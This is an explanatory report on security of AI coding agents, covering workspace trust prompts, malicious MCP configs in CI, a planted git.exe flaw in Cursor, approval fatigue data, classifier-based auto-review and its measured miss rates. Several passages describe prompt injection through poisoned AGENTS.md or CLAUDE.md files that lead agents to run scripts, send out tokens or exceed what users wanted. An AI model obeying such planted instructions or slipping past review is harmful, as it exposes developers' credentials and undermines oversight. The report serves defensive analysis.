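Many projects use continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds and tests each proposed change. Anthropic publishes a component that runs Claude Code on GitHub's CI service. No trust dialog appears there because nobody is at a terminal. Anthropic's documentation says that trust verification is off when the tool runs non-interactively with the `-p` option. Google's *Trusted Folders* also states that Gemini CLI cannot display its dialog in such an environment.

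Anthropic's component also enabled a project's MCP servers automatically when Adversa AI tested it. An attacker therefore only had to add a `.mcp.json` file to a pull request, a proposed change the project had not yet accepted. The researchers tried this on their own repository. Seconds after the job started, their server received the CI machine's environment variables, including a dummy secret they had planted. On a real project, those variables might include the keys for publishing its software.

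Adversa AI describes this attack as needing no human interaction, which is true where CI jobs start automatically. But according to GitHub guidance quoted in Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a job triggered from an outside contributor's copy of a repository may need a maintainer's approval. The maintainer can then inspect the change before the agent runs.

Anthropic's argument from consent fits this case poorly. Whoever set up the CI job agreed to run Claude Code on future pull requests but could not have inspected configuration that nobody had written yet. This weakens the claim that they accepted the risk for the whole project.

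### Changes after the user has said yes

The same problem arises on a developer's own machine, where one approval can cover months of later changes. Mindgard, the security firm whose reports preceded Zed's change of default, examined Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In its scenario, a developer trusts a harmless repository. Later, someone uses a stolen account to change the command for one of the repository's MCP servers. When the developer downloads the latest version and opens the agent, the new command runs without another prompt.

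Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and none accepted it as a vulnerability. Anthropic answered that trusting a workspace includes trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch harmful changes. OpenAI also said that the user had already trusted the repository, and that asking again after each change could cause approval fatigue, especially if several tools asked about the same change. Google classified the behaviour as intended.

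Mindgard thinks the original decision to trust a project should not automatically cover later changes. Someone who trusted a project in January did not choose to trust a contractor who joined in July, and the dialog did not warn them that their answer would cover the contractor's changes too. Mindgard also doubts that code review is enough. Someone reviewing a forty-file change could easily miss one altered word in `.mcp.json`, or might not know that the word determines which program starts.

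Editors can instead ask for approval again when a configuration changes. Check Point found in 2025 that Cursor tied its approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so an attacker could keep the name and replace the command. Cursor treated this as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-54136, and released a fix 13 days after disclosure. According to Mindgard, Cursor now asks again when the configuration changes. VS Code also requires confirmation when an MCP server's configuration changes.

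OpenAI's concern about fatigue is reasonable in general, but it matters less here. Mindgard expects most developers to see no such prompts in an ordinary week, because projects seldom change their MCP servers or hooks after setup. Mindgard gives no count of how often real projects edit these files, but if its estimate is roughly right, the prompts would be rare and concern something specific. By August 2026, Codex had adopted part of the idea. According to Datadog Security Labs, it skipped a new or changed hook until the user had reviewed it. The review covered the hook's definition but not the contents of any script it called, so an attacker could still change the script.

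### When an approval prompt names the wrong file

Anthropic has also relied on folder trust in a dispute about approval prompts. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, reports that malicious repositories could get agents in six coding tools to change files outside the project, in several cases while a dialog named a different file. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited this.

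Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem in their tools. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had sent no further update by the time Wiz published. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model because the user had confirmed trust in the directory and then approved the edit.

According to that reply, the user consents twice, but a user who sees the wrong file name has not agreed to the change that the agent makes. Wiz makes this argument but does not call it decisive. It treats whether the tool or the user must recognise a deceptive repository as a question of design philosophy. The case against Anthropic's position seems stronger here than in TrustFall, because a false file name can mislead even someone who reads every prompt with care, while a general question about trust may leave a user underinformed.

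Claude Code now warns users in this situation. Anthropic told Wiz that an internal review had led it to ship the warning in version 2.1.32 on February 5, 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. This corrects ITPro's account, which placed the change around the time Wiz revealed its findings. However, Wiz lists a later release, version 2.1.42, as affected, and this chronology doesn't explain why.

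### How do developers answer?

Clearer wording helps only if developers think about a trust prompt before they answer it, and Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security believes they do not. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, he argued that everyone clicks "Trust" because an AI tool is unusable in a project the user has not trusted. In practice, he said, the prompt "provides zero protection to the user".

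Weizman was speaking after Anthropic and Microsoft had both declined his own company's reports, citing Workspace Trust. The company had found that files in a project could expose other files on the computer through the browsers built into some AI coding tools. Anthropic's decisions were not obviously consistent, since it accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's.

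A developer who refuses to trust a folder because of something in the repository can also lose their own tools. Google says that in an untrusted folder, Gemini CLI connects to no MCP servers and loads no custom commands, including those the user has set up for every project. Refusing trust would be more practical if Google let globally installed tools run in untrusted folders, as Zed does.

The evidence that people click through trust prompts out of habit is weaker and doesn't support a claim about everyone. Adversa AI says developers do this dozens of times a week but gives no data for that figure. The request for automatic trust in *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)* came from a single user.

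Counting how often developers click "Trust" would not show whether the prompts protect them, because trusting a folder is usually the right choice. A developer who opened 200 folders in a year, two of them malicious, and accepted every prompt would be right 99% of the time but unprotected from both malicious folders. A useful study would have to give developers an unfamiliar project with something wrong in it, without telling them that the study was about security, and record how many declined to trust it. It could then vary the wording and the highlighted answer to see whether either made a difference.

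In Microsoft's early tests of Workspace Trust, people overlooked the notification. This is evidence about whether people notice the state of a folder, but it does not show how they would judge a stranger's code.

Some trust prompts protect even developers who ignore them, so "zero protection" is too strong a description of them all. VS Code has opened new folders in Restricted Mode since June 2026, so a developer who ignores its prompt stays protected. In the four command-line agents that Adversa AI tested, however, a developer who presses Enter without reading grants trust. The default answer is therefore important even if few people read the text.

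The advantage ends when the developer wants help from the agent, because using it requires granting trust in VS Code too. Weizman's claim is most plausible for people who opened the project to use the agent, since they can't do so until they accept the prompt.

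## Is code that runs on opening a folder a flaw or the user's choice?

Whether this is a flaw depends on why the code runs. Automatic tasks are a feature that some developers use, so a vendor can argue that users should decide when to allow them. But an editor can also run a stranger's program by mistake because it looks for one of its own tools in the wrong folder, as Cursor did on Windows. When Mindgard made the flaw public in July 2026, Cursor replied that customers decide which repositories they open. In August, it confirmed that it had corrected the search.

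### How a file named git.exe could run

An editor uses Git for jobs such as finding a repository's top folder. Git is a separate program, so the editor has to tell Windows which file to start. The safe way is to give the file's full path. If the editor gives only the name, Windows searches several folders in order. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) of the security company Cymulate explain in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* that Windows tries the current working directory before trusted system locations. If that directory is a stranger's repository, the stranger can supply the program that runs in place of Git.

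Suppose `quickbars` had a program named `git.exe` in its top folder. An affected version of Cursor would run it under the developer's account when the developer opened the folder. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows Calculator in place of malware. Cursor ran the file repeatedly while the project was open, so new Calculator windows kept appearing.

No model was involved, so approval prompts did not apply. The file was not a task either, so turning off automatic tasks would not have stopped it.

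Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that Cursor probably chose the file because it had given Windows the bare name, but that the firm had not verified this. He also said that VS Code does not behave this way, and that Cursor introduced the problem in its own version of the code.

### From the report to the fix

Mindgard first wrote to Cursor's security address. It later resubmitted the report through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, in which vendors pay researchers for the flaws they find.

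| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and reports it by email |
| January 15, 2026 | Cursor's security chief replies that an automated invitation to the bounty programme failed; Mindgard resubmits |
| January 16 | The report is closed as informative and out of scope, then reopened after HackerOne reproduces the flaw |
| February 16 to April 1 | Mindgard asks for updates and hears nothing from Cursor |
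| April 30 | Mindgard confirms the flaw in version 3.2.16, its last dated test |
| July 14 | Mindgard publishes the details |
| July 15 | Cursor responds in a forum announcement |
| July 17 | VulnCheck, a vulnerability intelligence company, publishes CVE-2026-63093 |
| August | Cursor confirms a fix and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later |

Cursor admitted in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner". Its process had worked for others in the same period. On February 13, three days before one of Mindgard's unanswered requests, Cursor published an advisory for a different Git-related flaw, which the security company Novee had reported.

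Sources disagree about when the fix arrived. A customer in the Cursor forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026) cited press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson said the flaw was "addressed on July 13, 2026", the day before Mindgard published. Forkast (2026), a news site, also reported a silent patch on that date, citing Tech Times. But It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (2026) quotes Cursor telling Dark Reading, a trade publication, "I can confirm we are addressing this", which describes unfinished work. Cursor's July 15 announcement did not mention a fix.

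The version numbers neither confirm nor rule out a fix on July 13. The Hacker News gave 3.11, released on July 10, as the current version when it reported the disclosure, so version 3.13.25 probably came later. Cursor recommends 3.13.25 but doesn't call it the first version with the fix, and an earlier build may have contained it. The customer said that "a recent build" no longer ran a planted `git.exe`, but gave neither the version nor the date. Mindgard had tested nothing newer than the April version, so it cannot narrow the range. A cautious user can therefore rely only on 3.13.25.

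### How other vendors ruled

A month before Mindgard published, Kalendarov and colleagues had described the same weakness in four command-line and desktop tools for Windows. The vendors had the same kind of evidence in front of them and reached different decisions. By June 4, 2026, none had released a fix:

| Tool | When it ran the planted program | Vendor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | At startup, before the trust prompt | GitHub accepted the report, paid a bounty and rated the severity low |
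| Gemini CLI | At startup | Google accepted the report as valid |
| Codex desktop app | When the user opened the folder | OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" |
| Cursor's command-line agent | At the first request after a restart | Cursor closed the report as informative |

OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who can replace `git.exe` remotely already has access to the system. That would be true of the real Git, which is installed in a protected folder. But the attack instead adds another file named `git.exe` to a project, which anyone who publishes a repository can do.

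Cursor wrote that findings which require a malicious program "lack an attack vector", meaning a way for the program to reach the victim. A repository is one such way, and Kalendarov and colleagues had shown another, in which a prompt injection led Cursor's agent to write the program into the project without asking for approval. They objected that Cursor's answer ignored this half of their report, but they received no reply.

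Amazon fixed the separate `tasks.json` flaw that Cymulate reported in Amazon's editor, Kiro. Since version 0.11, Kiro has asked the user before its agent changes such files.

### The case for shared responsibility

Cursor's announcement sets out what it calls a shared responsibility model, in which customers decide which repositories, prompts, MCP servers and rules they bring into their environment, and Cursor provides controls to manage the risk. Cursor's bounty programme generally excludes findings that depend on malicious material already being in that environment. Cursor points customers who expect to handle such material to Workspace Trust, which an organisation can enforce on all its machines.

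A reasonable argument supports this. Workspace Trust is based on the idea that users are better placed than the editor to judge a stranger's code. Many developers who open a project then build it, which runs whatever the build scripts contain. A planted `git.exe` gives an attacker little extra power over those developers. A vendor that treated every way for a repository to run code as a separate vulnerability would also return to the piecemeal fixes that Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust to end.

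The scope of a bounty programme also depends partly on what the company chooses to pay for, so a company can decline to reward a report and still correct the behaviour, as Cursor eventually did. Cursor said in its announcement that the practical risk was limited because the flaw affected only Windows and required a file with exactly the right name in the top folder. The Windows condition does limit who was exposed, but the file requirement is no obstacle to an attacker, who chooses the name and location of every file in the repository.

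### The case against it

Cursor treats opening a repository as a decision to accept its contents, but developers often open one to decide whether to accept them. They clone a library to see how it works or whether it is any good, and The Hacker News points out that this is how a stranger's program gets onto the disk. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Manifold made the same objection about the worktree flaw.

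Cursor leaves Workspace Trust off by default because the setting affects the AI features, and a developer who turned it on would still have to trust `quickbars` before the agent could help. In the affected versions, Workspace Trust could therefore protect someone who read the files first and noticed a program that did not belong there, but it offered much less protection to someone who wanted the agent's help reading them.

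Workspace Trust may not have stopped the attack. Cursor says that Restricted Mode prevents malicious repositories from running code automatically, but Mindgard did not test this. The Hacker News noted that the outcome depends on whether Cursor looked for Git before or after it checked the folder's trust. Copilot CLI ran the planted program before showing its trust prompt, so it is not safe to assume that Cursor checked trust first.

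A more basic objection is that the behaviour had no use. Automatic tasks save some developers work, so blocking them takes something away. But probably no developer wants an editor to ignore the installed Git and run a file of the same name from whatever project is open. Cursor told the customer in the forum thread that the editor now finds Git by a checked, absolute path and that Windows no longer searches the opened folder. This prevents the attack without prompting the user or disabling any AI feature. Shared responsibility makes sense when users must give something up for safety and should decide whether it is worth it, but here they had almost nothing to give up.

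Makers of comparable tools have usually treated such behaviour as a flaw, even when the victim had to do more than open a folder:

- In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core, a program that stores Git logins, could run a malicious `git.exe` from the top of a repository during a recursive clone, which also downloads the projects nested inside it. The flaw became CVE-2020-26233 and its developers fixed it.
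- In 2025, the developers of Git GUI, a graphical program for Git, fixed a similar fault in eight release series. According to Rapid7 (2025), a repository could include its own `sh.exe`, which ran when a Windows user chose one of two menu items.
- In October 2026, GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) described a flaw in a desktop Git client for AI-assisted development. A repository's own Git configuration could run a command when the developer viewed a file's changes. An ordinary clone does not carry that configuration, so this attack is harder to deliver than a planted `git.exe`. It still received an advisory, a CVE and fixed versions.

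The Git project fixed another flaw of this kind in November 2026, which let a malicious repository run code during a recursive clone. Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) reports that the update came with corrected builds for six older release series. Users who could not update at once were told to clone only from trusted servers. This resembles Cursor's advice about untrusted repositories, but in Git's case the advice was a stopgap until people installed the fix.

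These precedents do not settle the argument over automatic tasks, MCP servers or hooks, which run by design. Anthropic's position on trusted folders concerns such features, and the dispute there is about whether the user understood the trust prompt. The case for calling the `git.exe` behaviour a flaw is much stronger, because it was not a feature and Cursor showed no prompt by default.

Vendors also differ when the user has made no choice that could count as consent. *CVE-2026-35603* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes a Windows folder from which Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all loaded settings for every user of a computer. Any ordinary account could write to the folder, so one user could make commands run in a colleague's session, even if the colleague never opened a suspicious project. Anthropic moved its settings to a protected folder, accepted a CVE and emailed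 the affected customers before making the change. Google promised only to change its documentation, OpenAI had committed to no fix, and Cursor had given no verdict after five months. Anthropic's fix is consistent with its general argument from consent. The episode suggests that slow handling of reports may explain Cursor's response as much as any principle about responsibility does.

### What a ruling changes

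A vendor's ruling on whether something is a flaw determines whether the researcher is paid. It also affects whether users are told about the problem, which matters more to them. Companies learn which machines need an update largely from advisories (vendors' notices about a flaw and its fix) and CVEs (public reference numbers for known vulnerabilities). The Hacker News checked all 33 advisories that Cursor had published by July 15 and found none that covered `git.exe`.

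The customer in the forum thread wrote that their security team had stopped the use of Cursor when the news broke, because the coverage made the flaw sound unresolved and Cursor had published no statement to check it against. The customer added that most security reviews will not accept press reports in place of a vendor's statement. The customer wanted to keep using Cursor but could not show that it was safe. Cursor called the criticism fair, promised to work on how it communicates such issues, and added the fix to its July announcement.

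An outside organisation can fill part of the gap. VulnCheck assigned the CVE without waiting for Cursor to issue one, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, passed on the warning the same day in *CVE-2026-63093* (2026). Both list a severity of 8.7 or 8.8 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system, far above Cursor's "informative" and GitHub's "low" for a similar fault.

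But an outsider may not know which versions are safe. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), last updated on July 28, lists by number only the version Mindgard tested in April and gives no fixed version. The entry marks other versions as affected by default, but the data that scanning software matches against installed programs covers only 3.2.16. A company that relied on that match could miss a vulnerable copy of the version before or after it.

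Vendors decide separately whether to call something a vulnerability, whether to fix it and whether to announce the fix. Users on old versions depend most on the announcement. GitHub agreed that the Copilot CLI finding was valid and paid for it, but its policy is not to disclose low-severity reports, so users heard of the problem from Cymulate. Cursor ruled Mindgard's report out of scope but still changed the code.

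### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

European law will take some of these decisions away from vendors. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements" supplied commercially in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. The term includes standalone software if its expected use involves a connection to a device or network, which covers a commercial editor that sends requests to an online model. The Act does not apply to open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

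Annex I of the Act requires such products to come with a "secure by default configuration". The only stated exception is for tailor-made products, where the manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise. An editor that anyone can download is not tailor-made. Under the text adopted in 2024, this duty applies from December 11, 2027. It covers products already on the market by then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterward, so it is debatable whether it would cover an existing editor that changes every few weeks.

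The Act does not mention Workspace Trust or prescribe particular settings. Its requirements apply "where applicable" and based on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so Cursor could argue that other safeguards make its default secure enough. That would be hard to argue for automatic tasks, since approval prompts and the agent's sandbox do not cover them. The assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. Opening an unfamiliar repository in a code editor is easily foreseeable, which weakens any defence that the customer chose to open it.

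Other parts of Annex I are more directly relevant to `git.exe`. Manufacturers may not supply a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, again subject to the risk assessment. Once they release a security update, they must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the information users need to identify affected products. In justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update, but never publishing an advisory for a fix would be hard to reconcile with the rule. These duties also start in December 2027.

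One obligation that began earlier, on September 11, 2026, requires manufacturers to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability. On the public evidence, Mindgard's finding would not have triggered that duty, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only a proof of concept when it assessed the flaw on July 17.

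## How often do developers turn off approval prompts, and what replaces them?

The most detailed public figures are for Claude Code, where a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that runs everything without asking. Many other users keep the prompts but add exceptions broad enough to let almost any command through. OpenAI and Cursor describe similar habits among their own users but give no counts. Since mid-2026, Cursor and Anthropic have started many developers in a mode where a classifier, rather than the developer, reviews commands, so these developers don't need to turn the prompts off.

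### The modes and their defaults

The main tools offer a similar range of modes under different names.

| Tool | Most prompts | In between | Fewest prompts | Starting mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Allowlist, with an empty list | Allowlist with a sandbox; Auto-review | Run Everything | Auto-review for new users (since May 2026) |
| Claude Code | Manual | `acceptEdits`, `plan`, `auto` | `bypassPermissions` | `auto` on Pro, Max and Team plans; Manual on Enterprise plans and API keys (September 2026) |
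| Codex | Read-only sandbox, with prompts for anything more | Default; Auto-review | Full Access | Default, with the user answering prompts (mid-2026) |
| Copilot in VS Code | A prompt for each action that needs approval | Global approval with a terminal sandbox | Global approval alone | Apparently prompts (March 2026) |

Auto-review appears to be Cursor's default mode, although the company's security page still listed requiring approval for terminal commands as the default in September 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, records that Cursor revised its security pages in June to present Auto-review as the default. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor employees Gomes and McPeak explain that new users start in this mode and existing users can switch it on.

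The security page's description was already too simple before Auto-review. In the forum thread *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, Cursor's staff describe an earlier default in which commands ran without a prompt as long as they stayed inside the sandbox. A new Cursor user can therefore expect most terminal commands to run without a prompt.

Cursor also encouraged existing users to switch to Auto-review. In June 2026, Paul_Boudreaux, who had chosen Allowlist, reported in the thread *Run mode not respected* that the approval prompt now contained a ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Approving one command with the box ticked switched all later commands to that mode. Cursor replied that the box was an intentional nudge, but conceded that it did not make the user's consent clear enough. In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, Cursor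 staff argued that Auto-review is safer for most Allowlist users, who "simply click Run on every command".

Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code on August 14, 2026. Until then, sessions started in Manual mode unless the user had chosen another. Enterprise customers will get the new default later, after Anthropic warns their administrators. In Manual mode, prompts for shell commands can now offer the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Claude Code ignores project settings that request `auto` or `bypassPermissions`, so a repository cannot choose either mode for the developer.

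Codex combines a sandbox with prompts. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a third-party guide, the agent can by default read any file but write only in the project and temporary folders, and it has no network access. Commands run without a prompt within those limits, and Codex asks for approval before the agent goes beyond them. Another guide from the same site, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), reports that these requests go to the user unless a setting sends them to a reviewing model.

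GitHub described global approval in VS Code as a setting that developers turn on, which implies that approval prompts were the default in March 2026. Neither GitHub nor Microsoft appears to have published how many people use the setting.

### What the usage figures count

When it changed the default, Anthropic published several measures of how people had been using Claude Code. They appear in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026):

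- Users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`.
- 62% of users had used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
- In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

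Only the second figure measures how often the prompts were off altogether. It counts sessions, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones, and it includes any sessions inside containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable. The 62% is much broader because it includes even someone who once exempted a single harmless command.

The rules in the last figure can matter as much as the mode. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent gives it. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Nearly half of users in the first case, or nearly a quarter in the second, still see prompts but have exempted the commands that can do the most damage.

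Experienced users increasingly let Claude run without any manual approval, according to an earlier Anthropic study reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The data cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so they leave out the earliest users and all automated runs. Anthropic cautioned that some of the change may come from users adjusting a strict default to suit preferences they already had.

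*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of the same records that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have replaced approval of each step with general supervision. That can work well when an agent misunderstands a task, but it is less useful against theft, because a script can send out a cloud token before anyone reacts.

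Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the rest to approve actions this way (61% against 67%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. This gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will make developers review actions more closely, though it does not show that awareness causes them to review less.

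The survey relied on self-reported behaviour. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid research panel, and did not aim for a representative sample. They also asked about approving prompts without paying attention, which is different from turning them off.

Public repositories are a poor source for the missing numbers on how often developers turn off approval prompts, because developers usually keep their personal settings in their home directory. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), for example, compares security rules written in `CLAUDE.md` with Claude Code's built-in controls, but uses only text from public repositories. Since Claude Code now ignores `bypassPermissions` in a project's settings, even a complete count of committed files would miss the developers who use that mode.

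For Codex, OpenAI has described only its own staff's approval settings. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python`, but gives no percentage and no figure for Full Access. Cursor has published how often its classifier interrupts users, but apparently not how many users choose Run Everything.

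### Why people switch prompts off

The most obvious reason developers turn off approval prompts is how often the prompts interrupt work. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have stopped the work until someone answered an approval request. Many such requests are for ordinary network calls or small Python scripts.

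Prompting for every file edit and shell command also prevents developers from starting a large job and walking away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. If the agent stops for permission after two minutes, it may wait all afternoon.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. The study concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Because it covers only reports of damage, it cannot show how common automatic approval is or how often it leads to damage.

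After enough harmless requests, developers approve out of habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue, so tools should not treat it as a stable preference. A "don't ask again" button does treat it as one, because a single click, even one made out of fatigue, sets a lasting rule.

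### How many malicious prompts would get through?

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is malicious, and a user approves 93% of prompts regardless of their content. Out of 100,000 prompts, the user would approve 93 of the 100 malicious ones and refuse the other 7, along with 6,993 harmless ones.

This result depends on the assumption that the user ignores the content. A perfect reviewer, who refused only the 100 malicious prompts, would approve 99.9%, which is more than either of Anthropic's figures, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. That gap may reflect carelessness, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

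A better test is to show people a dangerous prompt and see what they do. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers approved it 910 times. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, which let 116 through. Applied to the 100 malicious prompts in the example, the rates work out as follows:

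| Reviewer | Malicious prompts that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| User who approves 93% regardless of content | 93 |
| Testers, on average | 86 |
| Testers early in a session | About 83 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 95 |
| Claude Code's classifier | 11 |

The testers' average is the best measured figure to use in place of the assumed 93, and it changes the answer very little. Attention also fell over a session, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue. People showed little sign of noticing dangers the classifier missed, since they stopped only six commands that it would have allowed.

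Real developers might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had no files or credentials to lose. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more attentive. Anthropic ran the comparison to support a change to its own product, and nobody appears to have repeated it independently.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the classifier's result may not carry over to less obvious ones. In the `quickbars` example, the poisoned `AGENTS.md` leads the agent to propose a diagnostic script with a harmless name. A tired user would probably approve it, and a careful one might too.

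### Replacing the user with a classifier

A classifier can review every command without tiring, but it needs enough information to judge what the command would do. The three vendors give their classifiers different information.

Claude Code allows some actions without review, such as reading files and editing them inside the project. The classifier reviews most other actions, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier towards approval. It also removes the contents of files the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders anything the first one flagged.

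This design has a drawback in `quickbars`. The classifier would receive the request for a chart and the command to run the diagnostic script, but not the script itself if it came with the repository. As Anthropic first described the defaults, the classifier treats the repository the developer is working in as trusted, but has a rule against running code cloned from external repositories. Both the trust and the rule apply to a stranger's library opened as the current project.

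Cursor's classifier can open a script before judging it. That should help with `quickbars`, although it also exposes the classifier to text the attacker wrote. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that the reviewing model in Codex receives a shortened transcript that includes tool outputs, and that it examines only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. The diagnostic script could therefore start without review, but uploading the tokens would need permission.

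When a classifier blocks an action, the agent normally tries a safer approach. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewing model denied 7 of the 720 requests, and only 3 of the 7 denials ended with a question to the user. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of Cursor's Auto-review chats included at least one interruption. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor shows a prompt if the agent still judges a blocked action sensible, so users need to be most careful with the few prompts that remain.

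The published error rates vary with the test. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a company employee wanted. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. OpenAI's reviewing model caught 90.3% of artificial cases of an overeager agent and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three categories of attack. Each company wrote its own tests, so the results can't be used to rank the products.

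Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in `auto` mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% in `bypassPermissions`, without the classifier, so their resistance comes more from the models than from the review. In Codex, Full Access raised the rate to 19.03%, which suggests that its safeguards stopped many attacks. The attacks came through browser tools, and OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test.

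Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in `auto` mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

The AI Now Institute reported in July 2026 that instructions hidden in a repository could lead Claude Code and Codex to run malicious code despite classifier review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

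Anthropic called the classifier-based `auto` mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment with paid testers suggests that few people keep reviewing carefully for long, but a developer may well do so for a short, sensitive task.

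### Replacing the question with a sandbox

A sandbox reduces approval prompts without evaluating commands, because the tool has to ask only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. It adds that sandboxing works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

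The user who called Cursor's earlier default dangerous had opened the root of the disk as the project. The sandbox confined the agent to the project, as intended, but in this case that included the whole computer. Cursor's staff agreed that this breaks the safety model.

Broad permission rules can undo the limits too. In Codex, a rule that allows every `python` command lets those commands run outside the sandbox and bypass the reviewing model. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests. Claude Code suspends its broadest rules in `auto` mode but restores them when the user switches to another mode.

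## How does a poisoned rules file steer an agent, and why do reviewers miss it?

A poisoned rules file works because the coding tool passes it to the model as standing instructions before the developer's first request. In Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the repository's instructions take precedence over the developer's general ones. Reviewers can miss the attacker's text because some characters do not appear on screen. Attackers often don't need invisible characters, though, because rules files tend to be long and full of routine advice, and an instruction to run a script looks much like the lines around it.

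### From the disk to the model

When a developer starts Claude Code in `quickbars`, the program looks for a `CLAUDE.md` in that folder and in every folder above it. According to Anthropic, it joins the files it finds into one text, with the file nearest `quickbars` last. It sends this text as a user message after the system prompt, which holds the tool's own instructions to the model. A `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder loads later, when the agent reads a file in that subfolder. As of June 2026, Claude Code loaded an `AGENTS.md` only if the project's `CLAUDE.md` imported it or linked to it.

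OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex reads instruction files from the top of the repository down to the current folder. Codex takes at most one file from each folder and by default stops adding files once they total 32 KiB. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), each item in the prompt has a role that determines how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gives project instructions the user role, so an `AGENTS.md` written by a stranger has the same rank as the request the developer types.

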